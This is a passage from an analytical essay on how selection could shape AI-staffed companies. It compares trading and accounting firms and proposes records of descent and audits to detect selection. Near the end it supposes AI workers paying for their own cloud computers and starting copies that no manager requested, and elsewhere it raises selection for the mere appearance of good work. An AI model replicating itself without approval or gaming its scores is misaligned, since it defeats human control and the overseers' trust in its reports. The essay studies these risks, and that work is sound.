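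Boudry and Friederich reply by citing two industries where competition did not erode safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, partly because passengers care about safety and airlines investigate accidents thoroughly. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to lower its standards. Regulation and liability law helped in both cases.

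The dangers of aviation were far more visible to outsiders than the risk that quantitative funds shared. Passengers don't need to understand engines if investigators can find and publish the cause of a crash. AI-staffed companies could resemble either industry in how visible their risks are. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems are harder to understand than reactors and can fail in more ways, but they don't think this would make the systems selfish.

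Müller and colleagues are more worried. They argue that even a fully controlled breeding program can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behavior, and behavioral tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 3,300. A company that used it for a million tasks a day might have about 300 failures a day.

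Failures that common would probably be discovered quickly. The more dangerous ones depend on conditions that have not occurred yet, as the losses of August 2007 depended on many funds selling at once. Even if a million copies work well for a year in calm conditions, that is almost no evidence of how they would behave in a crisis. Shareholders would find this even harder to judge. Patel expects an automated company's management to know nearly everything about the business, and its shareholders to know no more than they do today. Shareholders would have to rely on results, as hedge fund investors do.

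### Failures with a common origin

Funds that held similar portfolios lost money together in 2007, and AI models from different companies make many of the same errors. Hendrycks expects AI systems to remain varied, because different jobs need different skills and mixed groups make better decisions. But a company may find it cheaper to adapt one supplier's model to every job, and its competitors may choose the same supplier.

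Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure every year. If the failures are independent, about one company fails in a typical year, and the others can learn from it. If all the companies share one fault, there is a 99% chance each year that none of them fails and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is one failure a year in both cases. But when the fault is shared, every company has a perfect record until they all fail, so they have no earlier failure to learn from.

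Shared errors need not do as much damage elsewhere as they did in trading, where each fund's selling hurt the others. If two accounting firms make the same mistake in two clients' books, neither mistake makes the other worse. Errors that come from a shared model are also easier to fix, because an engineer who corrects the model can update every copy, whereas retraining a whole profession takes years.

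Losses could still spread through something the companies share, such as their lenders. If banks learned that one widely used model had misstated thousands of companies' accounts, they might stop lending to every company that used it, including those whose accounts were correct. The trading losses are therefore most relevant to industries where one company's failure quickly changes the prices or credit that others depend on.

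### A trading firm and an accounting firm

A hypothetical accounting firm staffed by AI would differ from a trading firm in most of the ways that matter for selection.

| | Trading firm | AI-staffed accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| When rivals copy a method | The method's profit shrinks toward zero | The extra profit shrinks, but the method still saves money |
| When results arrive | Profit or loss every day | Speed and cost at once, errors perhaps years later |
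| What a copied worker lacks | Credit, fast connections, private data | Clients, licenses, a reputation |
| Who stops a failing firm | Lenders, sometimes within a day | Clients and regulators, often after years |
| When firms share an error | Each firm's sales increase the others' losses | The losses mostly just add up |

Suppose the accounting firm tries a new method that cuts the cost of a tax return by 10% but doubles the rate of serious errors, from 0.5% to 1%. The firm notices the saving within weeks. If it files 10,000 returns and the tax authority examines 1% of them two years later, the authority will find an average of about one serious error, compared with half an error under the old method. The firm couldn't tell from this that the error rate had doubled. The authority would have to examine about 2,400 returns prepared by each method for the expected gap to reach two standard errors,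 so the firm would have to file about 240,000 of each.

The firm could avoid the wait by carefully rechecking 2,400 returns of each kind itself, but a competitor that skipped this expense could charge less. A trading firm gets a score every day automatically, while an accounting firm gets an accurate one only if its managers, clients or regulators insist on it, so their choices would do more to determine which AI workers multiply. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with breeding, and the danger of breeding for the wrong thing, therefore apply more to accounting than to trading.

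Bad methods would also have longer to spread. An accounting firm collects its fees before anyone finds its errors, and it can use the money to make more copies of the AI workers that made them. The firm can still fail suddenly once clients lose confidence. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, collapsed in 2002, within a year of its client Enron's bankruptcy.

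Fast closure can eliminate good strategies, however. In August 2007, lenders and risk limits forced some funds to sell positions that recovered the next day. Slower judgment might have kept more good strategies running, along with some bad ones.

Price impact limits the size of a trading firm, but an accounting firm that doubled its AI staff would mainly need more clients, so the best accounting firm could become much larger than its competitors. According to the economist Ronald Coase, companies exist because organizing work internally is often cheaper than buying it on the market. Patel also expects automated companies to grow because AI staff who communicate almost perfectly would make internal work even cheaper.

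If a few very large companies replaced thousands of small ones, selection would have few companies to act on, but it could continue inside each company. Patel suggests that an automated company might give more money and computing power to the departments that perform best. This internal selection could be much faster than selection among companies, but it would depend on scores that the company's own managers chose.

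### What selection would look like in company records

A trait can become common among AI-staffed companies because their managers all decide to adopt it. To show that selection was responsible, a researcher would need to know which workers were copies of which, and how many copies each one left. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact AI systems keep such records of descent, covering the systems' instructions, memories, tools and later modifications.

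Rana and Singh would also have assessors check for five properties that together make evolution possible: the system can create new copies, the copies keep what earlier ones learned, something introduces changes, some versions do better than others by a measure such as market performance, and the system can act on the outside world. The list is meant to help decide when an AI system needs stricter regulation, but it would apply equally well to an automated company.

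The records could show why carelessness spread in the company with the careless teams. If each team kept its habits and the careless ones left more copies, selection caused the change. If every team left the same number of copies but individual teams stopped double-checking, the cause was learning or an instruction from management. Most real cases would involve both, and the Price equation could divide the total change between selection and changes within teams.

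Selection also predicts that a trait measured today will forecast which teams have more copies next year. The trait has to be measured in advance because a researcher who looked only at the winners afterwards could mistake luck for a cause. A trait that was hitchhiking, or spreading only because successful teams happened to have it, would also pass this test, so the company would need an experiment. It could make a random half of its careless teams resume double-checking. If those teams were then copied less often than the other careless teams, carelessness had helped teams multiply, but if they were copied just as often, it had spread by accident.

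The company could recheck old work from each generation of teams to detect hidden risk. If speed scores kept improving while the rechecks found more and more errors, that would be strong evidence that the company was selecting for the appearance of good work. A stress test under unusual conditions would be even better, because old work covers only situations that have already occurred.

Selection among companies would leave different evidence from selection among teams within one company. New companies would have to resemble the successful ones they came from in how they hire, check and control their AI staff, and the resemblance would have to last for several generations of companies. Today's public data on hedge funds can't show whether this happens, because they record how many funds open and close but not which methods each new fund inherited. If the most successful automated companies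 mostly grew instead of founding others, the evidence would be in their shares of the industry's capital.

Records of who approved each copy of an AI worker would help distinguish breeding from the ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh would prohibit AI systems from renting cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision. If audits found AI workers that had paid for their own computers and started copies no manager had requested, this would show that people no longer fully controlled which ones multiplied.
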